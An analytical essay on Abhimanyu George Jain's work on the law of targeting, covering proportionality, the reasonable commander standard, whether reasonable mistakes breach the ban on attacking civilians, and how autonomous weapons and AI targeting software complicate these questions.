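# Abhimanyu George Jain on Autonomous Weapons, Proportionality and the Reasonable Commander

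## Who is Abhimanyu George Jain, and what must a commander judge before an attack?

Abhimanyu George Jain is an international lawyer who works on the law of targeting, the rules on who or what armed forces may attack, when and how. This law is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires a commander who plans an attack near civilians to weigh the number of people it may kill against the military advantage it may bring. Armed forces now use software for parts of that task. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) mentions analysing intelligence, generating and identifying targets, and assessing collateral damage, which is the harm that an attack on a military target does to civilians and their property.

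Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which proposes targets or estimates harm while a human decides on the attack. No treaty defines "autonomous weapon system", and Gaeta and Bo, in their *Introduction* to a 2023 journal issue on responsibility for such weapons, cite a survey that found at least twelve definitions. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, use a workable definition: a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Some such weapons are decades old. Heller (2023) cites the long-standing defensive use of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships use against incoming missiles.

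Bruun and colleagues also describe how these weapons work. Each weapon has a target profile, which is a set of technical indicators that its sensors and software can recognise, and it applies force when something in its surroundings matches that profile. A human may supervise the weapon and may be able to override it, but it applies force without a human command. The person who activates it may therefore not know what it will hit, where, or when. Any judgement about nearby civilians has to be made earlier, and often with less information, than for a bomb aimed at a known building.

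### The rules in Additional Protocol I

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Bruun and colleagues list these rules as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the Protocol, such as the United States.

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it both makes an effective contribution to military action and would offer a definite military advantage, in the circumstances at the time, if destroyed, captured or neutralised.

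Proportionality applies once the target has passed that test. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol sets no ratio between civilian harm and military advantage, and no ceiling on civilian harm.

The proportionality weighing also cannot justify an attack aimed at civilians. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars, tried Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose corps encircled Sarajevo. In *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), it held that the ban on targeting civilians has no exception for military necessity.

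Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, even where that harm would not be excessive. They must refrain from any attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack, even after it has begun, if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is difficult to meet with a weapon that selects its targets after release, because a person or a system has to notice the change in time.

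### Estimates and evaluations

Before an attack, a commander must answer some questions of fact and forecast, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, how many people sleep in the building next to it, how far the weapon's fragments fly, and how often it misses. These questions have answers, even if nobody knows them at the time, and investigators can later show that an estimate was wrong. The commander must also judge whether the harm would be excessive, and two officers who agree on every fact and estimate can still disagree about that.

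A committee advising the ICTY prosecutor met this difficulty when it reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign against Yugoslavia. Its report of 2000 gives two easy cases. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people in it knit socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing a field nearby does not make an ammunition dump immune. Most real cases fall somewhere between, and there, the committee wrote, the comparison is often between unlike quantities and values. It listed the questions that remain open for anyone who applies the rule:

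- what relative values to give to military advantage and to harm to civilians
- what to include in the totals
- over what time and area to measure
- how far a commander must expose his own forces to danger in order to spare civilians

Suppose a program estimates that a strike on a radar station would kill four civilians, with a 90 per cent chance that the number would not exceed seven. Better sensors might narrow the range, but the commander would still have to judge whether destroying the radar justifies seven deaths. Assessing military advantage likewise requires forecasting how long the loss of the radar would blind the enemy's air defences and evaluating how many civilian lives that time is worth.

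The line between facts and value judgments does not match the division between the rules, either. Distinction is often a factual matter. The committee thought that everyone would recognise a munitions factory as a military objective and an unoccupied church as a civilian object. But opinions differ over a communications system or a petrochemical plant that serves both soldiers and civilians. Precautions depend on what is "feasible", which depends partly on how much risk to its own troops an army will accept.

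Estimates can also contain hidden evaluations. A collateral damage figure might cover only the people within the blast radius, or it might add those who die a week later because a hospital has lost power. The program's designer has to choose, and so answers one of the committee's open questions before the commander sees the estimate. This is one reason why it is hard to confine the machine to counting and leave all the weighing to the human. Bruun and colleagues found that states seem to agree that autonomous functions may support evaluative judgements under IHL, within limits. Those limits are disputed, and much of the dispute is framed as a debate about meaningful human control.

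### The reasonable commander

If "excessive" has no measurable answer, a court needs somebody's judgement as a standard, but the Protocol doesn't specify whose. The usual reference point is a sentence in the committee's report suggesting that the relative values must be those of the "reasonable military commander". The committee reached this by elimination. It reasoned that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably not give the same weight to military advantage and to civilian injury, and that even commanders with different doctrine, experience or national histories would not always agree in close cases. But it expected that reasonable commanders would agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

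This is a slender origin for so influential a phrase. The committee was advising a prosecutor, not deciding a case, and it cited no judgment for its choice of a soldier over a civilian. It assessed a campaign of 38,400 sorties and about 500 civilian deaths, and recommended no investigation into any part of it. Carla Del Ponte, the prosecutor, opened none, according to the ICTY press release *Prosecutor's Report on the Nato Bombing Campaign* (2000).

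Three years later, the judges in the Galić trial wrote their own test, which is whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of what the attacker could know, would have had grounds to expect excessive civilian casualties. The judges wrote "person" where the committee had written "commander", and they put more stress on what the attacker could know than on how the attacker ranks values. Lawyers commonly treat the two tests as one standard. Jain does something similar for the rule of distinction, taking the reasonable person in the case law of the International Criminal Court (ICC) to be the reasonable military commander.

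Both versions require judging the attack from the moment before it happened. The Galić judges took this from the treaty's words "expected" and "anticipated", which refer to a forecast and not to a result. They also noted Germany's statement, on ratifying the Protocol, that one must judge a decision on the information available at the time and not with hindsight. Such a rule makes sense because a commander can comply only with a standard he can apply before he fires. The rule can count against the attacker as well as for him. In one of the shelling incidents in Sarajevo, half of the victims turned out to be soldiers, but the judges still found the attack disproportionate because of the civilian harm that was clearly foreseeable at the planning stage.

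An incident from the NATO campaign shows how much the assessment of an attack can depend on what the crew knows when it decides to strike. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a laser-guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight, too late for the crew to divert the bomb. The crew now knew that a train was on the bridge, and aimed a second bomb at the opposite end. The train had slid forward, and that bomb hit it too. At least ten people died. The committee considered the bridge a legitimate target and found too little basis for investigating the first strike. Even a critic estimated that the person guiding the first bomb had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second strike was reckless, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate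 it.

A commander who knows little must still meet the standard. According to the committee, commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence about targets and must direct their forces to use the technical means they have. By that reasoning, the information available includes a targeting program's output and whatever the commander knows about its errors. The committee added that if precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does not necessarily make them inadequate, a point that defenders of such programs may find useful.

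To convict someone who failed the test, the Galić judges also required proof that the accused launched the attack wilfully, knowing of circumstances that gave rise to the expectation of excessive casualties.

### Jain's career and writings

Before his doctorate in Geneva, Jain worked as a management consultant at McKinsey, a corporate lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright and a consultant to the Indian government on investment arbitration. The Graduate Institute's *Abhimanyu George Jain*, a profile from his doctoral years, lists him as admitted to practise law in India and in England and Wales.

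Jain's work on autonomous weapons grew out of a project that Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law at the same institute, led from July 2018 to June 2022. He was a research associate on it throughout. The Graduate Institute describes the project's focus as the criminal responsibility of people who use autonomous weapons, or who operate systems in which human and machine share the targeting decision.

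In his 2021 chapter, published in a volume on autonomous cyber capabilities, Jain examines when a soldier who deploys or relies on such a system can be guilty of a war crime before the ICC. For reasons of space he covers only the crimes that correspond to distinction, but he adds that the analysis may be extended, with the necessary changes, to other crimes in the conduct of hostilities. Extending it to proportionality would take more than small changes, because a court trying a disproportionate attack has to consider how the accused understood the word "excessive" as well as what he knew about the target. One of Jain's sources for the problem he addresses is a 2016 essay on individual responsibility for autonomous weapons by Neha Jain, a different scholar, so work by "Jain" on this subject may be by either of them.

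His 2023 article in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, which the profile lists under the provisional title "Autonomous Military Capabilities, Errors and Responsibility Under IHL", is about mistakes that lead to attacks on prohibited targets. According to Gaeta and Bo's summary, it too concerns the ban on attacking civilians. It relates to proportionality less directly, through the idea of a reasonable mistake, because a commander can be mistaken about the number of civilians near a target as well as the target itself.

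Jain's doctoral thesis, "Fig Leaf", which he defended in May 2023, comes closest to the weighing itself. In an interview that September, the Graduate Institute's *Balancing military necessity and humanity in the law of targeting* (2023), he explained that it disputes the common description of this law as a balance between the two. That description is most nearly literal for the proportionality rule, so the criticism matters a good deal for that rule. But he presented the thesis as an account of the whole law of targeting and did not discuss machines. The thesis won the SNIS Award 2024, which the Swiss Network for International Studies gives to the best thesis in its field from a Swiss university. In the Graduate Institute's *Critical Analysis of the Law of Targeting Wins the SNIS Award 2024* (2024), Jain said that he was turning it into a book.

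By then he had joined the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as a legal adviser on the team revising its commentaries on the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols. He still appears to be there. *Abhimanyu George Jain and Ellen Policinski*, an author note on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, lists both writers in that post. They were discussing the ICRC's updated Commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention in a personal capacity. *A thematic overview of the updated ICRC Commentary on Geneva Convention IV*, by Jain, Henckaerts and colleagues, surveys the same Commentary, which came out in 2025. That Convention protects civilians in armed conflict, but the targeting rules Jain examined in his earlier work are in Additional Protocol I. He has stated more than once that he completed the thesis before taking up the post and that it does not necessarily reflect the ICRC's views.

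## When does a mistaken attack break the law, and who sets the standard?

An army fires at a lorry it has mistaken for a rocket launcher. The lorry is carrying drinking water, and two civilians die. The soldiers did not mean to hit civilians, but Article 51 of Additional Protocol I provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack", and it does not mention mistakes. Lawyers disagree about whether the army's state has broken that rule.

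In his 2023 article, Jain argued that a mistaken attack does not break the law if the mistake was honest and reasonable. Gaeta and Bo, who edited the journal issue in which the article appeared, write that he drew on his reading of international practice and related this view to errors arising from autonomous weapons and from AI systems used in targeting decisions. He had sketched the idea in a footnote to his 2021 chapter, where he wrote that the law of targeting tolerates some errors and that the reasonable commander determines which ones, but that negligent and reckless attacks remain breaches.

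A mistake is honest if the attacker believed the target was military, and reasonable if a competent commander with the same information could have believed it too. Honesty alone would be a lenient test. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the judges asked what he could honestly have concluded from the situation as it appeared to him. On its face, Jain's test is stricter, because a commander can fail it despite an honest belief.

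In the lorry case, Jain also has the reasonable commander decide whether a belief about a fact was good enough to act on, which is a different task from weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

### Obligations of result and of means

The disagreement depends on the distinction between an obligation of result, which requires a state to guarantee an outcome, and an obligation of means, which requires it to make its best effort. Gaeta and Bo note that lawyers trained in the Romano-Germanic tradition know this distinction well, but most Anglo-American lawyers do not. A surgeon normally has an obligation of means, because he owes a patient skill and care but not a cure. A haulier who has promised delivery by Friday has an obligation of result, so he breaks the contract by arriving on Monday, however hard he tried.

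On the conventional view, the ban on attacking civilians is an obligation of result with some specific exceptions. Jain's reading brings it much closer to an obligation of means. Here is how the two readings apply to the lorry:

| What the commander did | Obligation of result | Jain's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate: he knew that the lorry carried water | Breach | Breach |
| Reckless: he saw that the identification was doubtful and fired anyway | Breach | Breach |
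| Negligent: he believed it was a launcher, but skipped a check that a competent officer would have made | Breach | Breach |
| Reasonable: he made every feasible check and was still wrong | Breach | No breach |

The readings differ only in the last row, on reasonable mistakes, but that difference matters a great deal to the victims. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party that violates its rules must pay compensation "if the case demands". If a reasonable mistake violates nothing, the families of the dead have no claim under that article, and any payment is voluntary. Armies also have a reason to classify as many of their errors as they can as reasonable mistakes.

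The second row leaves less room for dispute than it might seem, because Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A commander who fired despite real doubts about whether his targets were civilians can hardly call his mistake reasonable.

### The editors' objection

Gaeta and Bo were not fully convinced by Jain's article. They point out that the treaty expressly states its exceptions to the protection of civilians. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and an attack on a military target may lawfully cause some civilian casualties. The treaty has no such clause for mistakes. They argue that, outside the express exceptions, the ban on attacking civilians should be interpreted broadly, because the rules on the conduct of hostilities aim to give the victims of war the greatest possible protection.

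They also rely on the general law of state responsibility, which the International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out in articles it completed in 2001. The ILC's articles list the circumstances that excuse otherwise wrongful conduct, such as self-defence, and error is not on the list.

This last argument cannot settle the question by itself. A state needs an excuse only if it has broken a rule, and Jain claims that a reasonable mistake breaks none. Whether a breach requires fault depends on the rule. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) accepts that one must determine whether the rules on prohibited attacks require a subjective element, such as intent or negligence. She groups Jain with Marko Milanović, who wrote about mistakes of fact in a 2020 blog post, among those who think the targeting rules implicitly permit honest and reasonable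 mistakes. She herself thinks such mistakes make no difference to many of those rules, including the ban on attacking civilians.

If Gaeta is right, a state has almost no legal excuse for a mistaken strike. She considers force majeure the only listed excuse that might apply when an autonomous weapon hits something its user did not intend, and she doubts that a state could easily meet its conditions. Force majeure covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to comply. A state cannot invoke it after assuming the risk of the event, as it arguably does when it releases a weapon it knows sometimes misidentifies targets.

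Much therefore depends on what "object of attack" means. In ordinary speech, a soldier who aims at what he takes for a rocket launcher has not obviously made civilians the object of his attack. Wood takes a related position in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), arguing that the principle prohibits making civilians the object of attack and carrying out indiscriminate attacks. On this view, critics misunderstand the principle when they argue, as they often do, that autonomous weapons violate it because they cannot reliably tell protected targets from legitimate ones. If Wood is right, a civilian death does not prove a breach of distinction, but this does not show that every reasonable mistake is lawful.

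Gaeta answers the argument from aim with an argument from criminal law. The Elements of Crimes, a document that guides the International Criminal Court, lists two separate points for each of these offences: that the accused directed an attack, and that its object was civilian or otherwise protected. She argues that this description would make little sense if "directed" already meant "aimed at", so someone can direct an attack at civilians without knowing that they are civilians. Her argument is a good one for that court, but it transfers less easily to the Protocol. The court's rules deal with the accused's state of mind in a separate provision, and the Protocol's ban on attacking civilians has no such provision. The question of fault therefore remains open under the Protocol.

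Both sides can use the duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify targets. It is plainly an obligation of means, so the drafters knew how to write a duty of effort. They wrote the ban on attacking civilians differently, which supports Gaeta and Bo. Jain's side can reply that it would be strange to require only feasible checks and then find an attacker who had made all of them in breach. But other areas of law do combine a duty to take care with liability for harm caused despite that care, as when a driver must check the mirror but may still have to compensate a cyclist he hits after checking it.

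The editors' reading fits the text better, and Jain's case depends on what states have accepted in practice. That practice needs careful handling, because a state that has killed civilians by mistake has every reason to say it broke no law and loses nothing by saying so. Jain would have much better evidence if states had accepted the same explanation from an opponent that had killed their own civilians.

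### Errors made with machines

A strike can put a state in breach of the law only if it counts as an act of that state. In a 2023 study that Gaeta criticises at length, Bérénice Boutin doubted that a strike would count as one under the usual rules if nobody could stop the weapon after launch. Boutin thought the link between any human's conduct and the unlawful result would be too weak, and proposed treating the weapon as something that acts under the state's direction and control.

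Gaeta finds this inconsistent. Where an operator has only a limited chance to override the weapon, Boutin accepts the earlier decision to authorise its use as the link, and Gaeta sees no reason why that decision should not also be enough where there is no override. More basically, she objects that the ILC's rules do not require a causal link. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped those rules, treated attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. On this view, an attack is the state's if its soldiers launch the weapon in the course of their duties.

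Gaeta seems right about this. When a shell veers off course, nobody doubts that the strike is an act of the army that fired it. But attribution establishes only whose act the strike was. According to the ILC's commentary, it shows nothing about whether the act was lawful. One can therefore accept everything Gaeta writes about attribution and still agree with Jain that a reasonable mistake is not a breach.

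A reasonable mistake is harder to define when a machine has contributed to it. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, recounts a case from the invasion of Iraq. On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot air defence system misidentified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The operators had about a minute to decide. They could have overridden the system but trusted it, partly because they lacked proper training, and they shot down the aircraft, killing both crew members.

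Coco asks readers to imagine that the aircraft was civilian. If the ban is an obligation of result, the United States would have breached it. On Jain's reading, the answer depends on whose conduct is judged by the reasonable commander standard. Two soldiers with a minute to decide and a screen showing an incoming missile may well have acted reasonably, but an army that gave them the system without training them to question it may not have. If only the operators' conduct counted, a state could reduce its responsibility by giving them less time and information. To prevent this, the test has to cover the decisions to buy the system, test it, train people on it and deploy it.

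People's tendency to trust automated systems too much makes the problem worse. Coco cites experiments in which people with an automated aid did better than unaided people when the aid worked, but worse when it failed. Pilots trusted such aids too much even after being warned that the aids could be wrong. People also tend to rely more on a system the more reliable it has been. If "reasonable" means what a normal, competent operator would do, excessive trust in a machine may count as reasonable because it is normal. A standard based on what operators ought to do would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how much checking a well-tested machine requires, and armies and their victims are unlikely to agree.

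Machines also repeat their errors. Gaeta cites a 2016 report by Paul Scharre, who warned that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon. The first time a system mistakes a water lorry for a launcher, the commander may have had no reason to expect it. After several such strikes, any commander who knows about them has reason to expect another. So whether a mistake is reasonable depends partly on how well an army investigates its errors and passes on the findings. An army that does neither should not be able to plead ignorance, but Jain's test would need to treat the commander as knowing what his army should have told him.

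Marta Bo has since questioned whether it makes sense to look for one person's mistake. Her *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to an article in which Heller raised the prospect of highly accurate autonomous weapons that might comply better with distinction and proportionality. Bo objects to comparing humans with machines as if they worked separately. She argues that targeting errors arise in combinations of people and software, with agency and control spread among them, and she wants the law of war crimes to take account of such errors. Her argument concerns criminal responsibility, but it also applies to Jain's test. Each person in the chain may have made a small and reasonable mistake, and together these mistakes may still produce a strike that no competent army should have carried out.

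### How many mistakes are reasonable?

Jain's rule would matter less if reasonable mistakes were rare. The best evidence on how common mistakes are comes from the American air campaigns against armed groups. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, studied the US military's own assessments of civilian casualties and found that mistakes were far more common than generally acknowledged and that errors recurred. They conclude that some of these mistakes are criminally culpable, even though those responsible often escape accountability, and that states are legally responsible for preventing certain mistakes.

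Their conclusion is consistent with Jain's rule that a negligent mistake is still a breach, but their findings cast doubt on how many mistakes would pass his test. An investigator who reads a single casualty report may accept that the crew did what it could, while one who has read hundreds may notice that crews keep making the same error and that nobody has corrected the procedure behind it. Courts and lawyers usually apply the reasonable commander standard to one attack at a time, so they tend to miss this pattern.

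The incidents are also of different kinds. The contents of *Mistakes in War* (2024), a draft of the same article, include separate headings for:

- targets that the military misidentified
- civilians whose presence it failed to detect
- secondary explosions
- civilians who entered the target area after the weapon's release

Only misidentification raises Jain's question directly, because the attacker aims at a civilian he takes for a fighter. In the other cases, he may have hit the military target he intended but been wrong about who else would die. The proportionality rule and the duty to take precautions govern that mistake. A crew has a strong excuse if it could not have seen a child walking towards the target after the bomb had left the aircraft, but a weaker one if it failed to detect a family already in the building, and much depends on how long anyone looked.

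Talbert and Wolfendale go further in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*. They argue that calling accidental killings by American drones in Iraq, Syria, Afghanistan and elsewhere "honest errors" unjustifiably excuses the people involved from moral blame. Their claim is moral, and a state may have broken no law in a strike for which its officers deserve blame. But the claim is relevant to Jain's evidence, because if armed forces habitually describe their killings as honest errors, a lawyer who treats those descriptions as state practice will find a good deal of support for a rule that tolerates mistakes.

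Ideally, someone other than the attacker would decide which mistakes were reasonable. Nasu (2025), who teaches law at West Point, writes that institutional and practical constraints have led to different approaches to judging battlefield conduct, and calls for the law to be applied consistently, equally and objectively. Jain's reading makes it difficult to apply the law that way. Gaeta observes that outsiders already struggle to assess an attack because armed forces keep the relevant information secret, and that having to prove intent or negligence would make this harder. When a machine has chosen the target, even the armed forces may be unable to explain the choice. Under an obligation of result, an investigator need only show that the weapon hit a civilian target. Under Jain's test, the investigator must also find out what the commander knew and could have known, and the attacker holds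 most of that evidence.

### "Fig Leaf"

In his doctoral thesis, Jain argues at length against the deference that such a test gives to armed forces. He said in the 2023 interview with the Graduate Institute that he had found very little analysis of what the supposed balance between military necessity and humanity meant. He starts from the premise that law comes about through political processes of interpretation and does not exist "out there". He therefore examined how lawyers use the two ideas in arguments about the rules, and with what effects, instead of trying to define the ideas and then weigh them.

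He concluded that the law systematically subordinates humanity to military necessity rather than balancing the two. In his account, military necessity works as an "epistemic privilege" that lets military practice limit what anyone can claim on behalf of humanity. It also changes the law by letting military preferences erode concessions the law had already made. He argues that the law favours the armed soldier over the helpless civilian, and that it treats humane conduct as charity from those who wage war when those who suffer it should have a right to such conduct. For Jain, apparent limits on force are concessions that make force easier to use and defend. In his 2024 interview with the Graduate Institute, he described humanity as a fig leaf that conceals and legitimises the pursuit of military necessity.

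An epistemic privilege gives one group's claims to knowledge more weight than other people's. The reasonable commander standard is an obvious example, though Jain did not discuss it in either interview. When an officer testifies that there was no time for another check, or that any competent colleague would have read the footage as he did, his profession supplies both the evidence and the standard for judging it. The dead driver's family can say that the lorry came every Tuesday, but not what a reasonable commander would have made of it.

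The standard can also change as armies change. The chapter *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes the reasonable commander as a relatively subjective standard that leaves soldiers a significant margin of appreciation, and finds that IHL is evolving as armed forces adopt AI. For example, once most commanders rely on a targeting program, relying on it could become what a reasonable commander does, without any state having to agree to a new rule. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces have generally used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC warns that recent moves to loosen those constraints, along with swarms and AI in targeting, risk eroding existing legal limits. Jain described a similar process in general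 terms.

Some rules seem to count against Jain's thesis because they restrain armies. One is the ban on targeting civilians, to which the judges in the Galić case allowed no exception for military necessity. Jain can answer that armies gain legitimacy from such rules and give up little of value by accepting them. But this answer weakens the thesis, because if every restraint counts as a concession that serves military necessity, it is hard to imagine a rule that would be evidence against it. The narrower claim, that military practice has too much influence over what open-ended words such as "feasible" and "reasonable" mean, is easier to test and is probably enough to support most of his argument.

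The 2023 article excuses armies for reasonable mistakes, while the thesis condemns the law for deferring to armies. These positions are consistent if the article describes the law and the thesis criticises it. The tolerance of reasonable mistakes would even be a good example of the deference the thesis condemns, because military practice would have turned a ban with no exception for error into one that excuses reasonable errors.

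Jain's premise about how law comes into being makes this division harder to maintain. If interpretation makes the law, a scholar who argues in a leading journal that reasonable mistakes are lawful helps make them lawful. Gaeta and Bo had shown that another reading was available and that the text supported it. In the 2023 interview Jain called for an approach that "aggressively asserts the interests of humanity" and does not censor itself in advance by asking what armies will find practicable. Gaeta and Bo's reading fits this description. It would make the state answerable for the water lorry whatever the commander believed, and leave the question of punishing him to criminal law.

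## Can a machine make the proportionality judgment, and how much human control is required?

In his 2021 chapter, Jain distinguishes two ways a soldier can hand part of an attack to a machine. The soldier can deploy an autonomous system that carries out the attack, or can attack in reliance on what a system reports. The computer worm Stuxnet is an example of deployment. It needed human help to get into the computers of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, but then manipulated data there without further instructions from its makers (Liivoja and Väljataga 2021, in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, which also contains Jain's chapter). An officer who bombs a house because a program has marked it as a command post is relying on a system.

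Jain notes that early writers on responsibility imagined weapons that would both decide to attack and carry out the attack. Later writers, such as Merel Ekelhof in 2018, looked at software that supports human decisions at many stages of targeting. Jain calls the deployment of "killer robots", with no human able to intervene, an increasingly obsolete trope, though he thinks it still fits some cyber defences. The shift does not make responsibility easier to settle, because a single attack may now involve several points at which a person trusts a machine, and one can ask each time whether that trust was justified.

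An officer who relies on software can still weigh each attack individually, but one who deploys an autonomous weapon has to weigh in advance all the attacks it might carry out. Suppose a drone will hunt for radars over a district for six hours. The officer can limit the area and the hours, or have the drone hold fire if its sensors count more than three people nearby. But a limit of three people is a crude substitute for the proportionality rule, because the same limit applies whether the radar protects an airbase or is about to be scrapped.

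A more elaborate program could give each target a military value, multiply the expected civilian deaths by some weight, and strike if the military value is larger. The arithmetic is easy, but somebody has to choose the weight. If the designers instead train the program on past decisions, it will roughly reproduce the weights those commanders used, including any that were too low. So a machine can produce proportionality decisions, perhaps more consistently than officers do. But it would be applying a judgment about the value of lives that people made earlier, without knowing the circumstances of this attack.

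Defenders of delegation can reply that human judgment under fire is often poor. Jain accepts that over-reliance, under-reliance and mental overload can compromise a soldier's use of a machine. But he adds that biases are an unavoidable part of human thinking, and possibly a necessary one when they serve as mental shortcuts. They can be managed but never eliminated. He was writing about people who use machines, but his point also weakens the case for replacing those people. If an army removes a tired officer from the final decision, the system still depends on the choices of those who selected the data and set the thresholds, so errors can still come, as Bo argues, from people and software together.

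### Can a weapon take precautions?

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor who advised American commanders in Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq, argues in the same 2021 volume that autonomous weapons can themselves meet the obligation to take precautions. He adds that armies should review such systems very rigorously before using them, and possibly again as the systems learn. Jain neither adopts nor rejects this view, but even if Jensen is correct, Jain still looks for a human failure at an earlier stage. He writes in a footnote that a missing or inadequate review may still help to show what a soldier must have known.

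Machines are well suited to some precautions. At the Grdelica bridge, the person guiding the first bomb had a few seconds to react to the train. A weapon that recognised a train and turned away within one second might have saved the passengers. Such a weapon would need good sensors and a simple instruction not to hit trains. It would need to make a proportionality judgment only if destroying the bridge might be important enough to justify some risk to the people on it.

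Part of the disagreement over Jensen's claim may be about wording. A contribution to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) assumes that IHL binds the parties to a conflict and not their weapons. On this view, the right question is whether a party can comply when it deploys the weapon in a particular environment. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly treats distinction as a rule about how armies use weapons. Article 57 also places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

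A landlord may fulfil a duty to protect tenants by installing a smoke detector, but the duty remains the landlord's. Jensen's weapon could serve as a precaution in the same way. The army would still owe the duty, and would breach it by choosing a weapon that could not serve as a precaution in the place where it was sent.

### Two predicted deaths and twelve actual ones

In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store in a small town. His software predicts two civilian deaths. He judges that two deaths would not be excessive and approves the strike, but it kills twelve civilians.

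The death toll alone does not prove that anyone made a mistake. Suppose that twelve people meet in the hall next door on one evening in six, that the hall is otherwise empty, and that the software does not know which evening it is. The average death toll is then 12 × 1/6 = 2, so the software calculated correctly. But the commander learned very little from this figure, because the strike would kill either nobody or twelve people. Had he seen both possibilities, he might have waited to find out whether the lights were on. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object to treating the certainty the law requires as a fixed threshold. The example supports them, because a 90 per cent chance of being right may or may not be enough, depending on what happens in the other 10 per cent.

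Suppose the estimate was wrong because the software used a register of residents, and ten people who had fled another town moved into the cellar the night before. If the army kept its data as current as it feasibly could, and the commander could not have known about the newcomers, he has a good defence, because the proportionality rule concerns the harm he could expect. Jain's view that reasonable mistakes are lawful leads to the same answer.

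If the commander's own drone had filmed bedding and children's clothes in the yard that morning, a competent officer would have doubted the software's figure of two, and the commander's trust in it would have been unreasonable. This looks like the negligent error that Jain counts as a breach of IHL.

Suppose instead that the estimate is right and two people die, but the store holds only a few crates of obsolete shells that nobody intends to fire. The commander knows all this and still thinks destroying the store is worth two lives. His mistake is about what counts as excessive, and checking the facts more carefully would not have corrected it.

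Jain's account of error fits a wrong estimate, or unreasonable trust in one, better than it fits a wrong view of what is excessive. This is an inference, because his 2021 chapter deals with distinction and does not work through a case of this kind. A belief about who is in the cellar is true or false regardless of what any officer thinks, so whether a false belief was reasonable is a separate legal question. But the reasonable commander's judgment determines what counts as "excessive". If such a commander could have accepted two deaths for the old shells, the attack was proportionate and there is no mistake to excuse. If no reasonable commander could have accepted them, the mistake was unreasonable by definition.

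Software can hide this difference. If a program reports "proportionate" instead of a number, and it has given too little weight to civilian lives, the commander's acceptance of that value judgment looks like reasonable trust in a technical result. He could then plead a reasonable mistake about a question that the law expected him to judge. This is a good reason to have such programs report only their estimates.

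### Trusting the system or questioning it

As more officers use such software, courts will have to decide how much a reasonable commander would trust it. There is a decent case for trusting a system that the army has tested. If its estimates have been more accurate than officers' own in a thousand past strikes, an officer who overrides it on a hunch will usually end up with a worse estimate. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites his own earlier argument that the duty of "constant care" to spare civilians includes trying to use technology such as AI to inform those who plan attacks. If he is right, a commander who left a good program switched off might have to justify that decision.

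Voss (2025), in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, better supports a commander who asks questions. For Voss, a reasonable targeting decision depends on a fair evaluation of the evidence, including the quality of the sources, data and methods, the remaining uncertainties, and other possible explanations. Voss expects intelligence analysts to supply all this information. A commander needs it just as much when a program has done the analysis, and the bare figure "two" includes none of it.

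No commander can redo the program's calculations, but he can ask other things:

- when someone last updated the population data
- how wide the range around the estimate is
- whether the figure includes people who would die later because a clinic had lost power
- whether the army has tested the program in a town like this one

One can respect the program's record and still ask such questions to check whether the record applies. A thousand good estimates in open desert are weak evidence that the program will estimate well in a crowded port.

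A reasonable commander who has time can both trust the system and question it, but often there is little time. Khachatryan writes that targeting algorithms now shorten the decision cycle from days to minutes, and sometimes to seconds. An officer who has thirty seconds for each target will approve almost everything the program proposes, so a court should also look at whoever set that pace. A post on Völkerrechtsblog places responsibility for the proportionality analysis on the commander who authorises an attack, not the soldier who carries it out. When a system proposes hundreds of targets, the important authorisation may be the decision to work at that pace.

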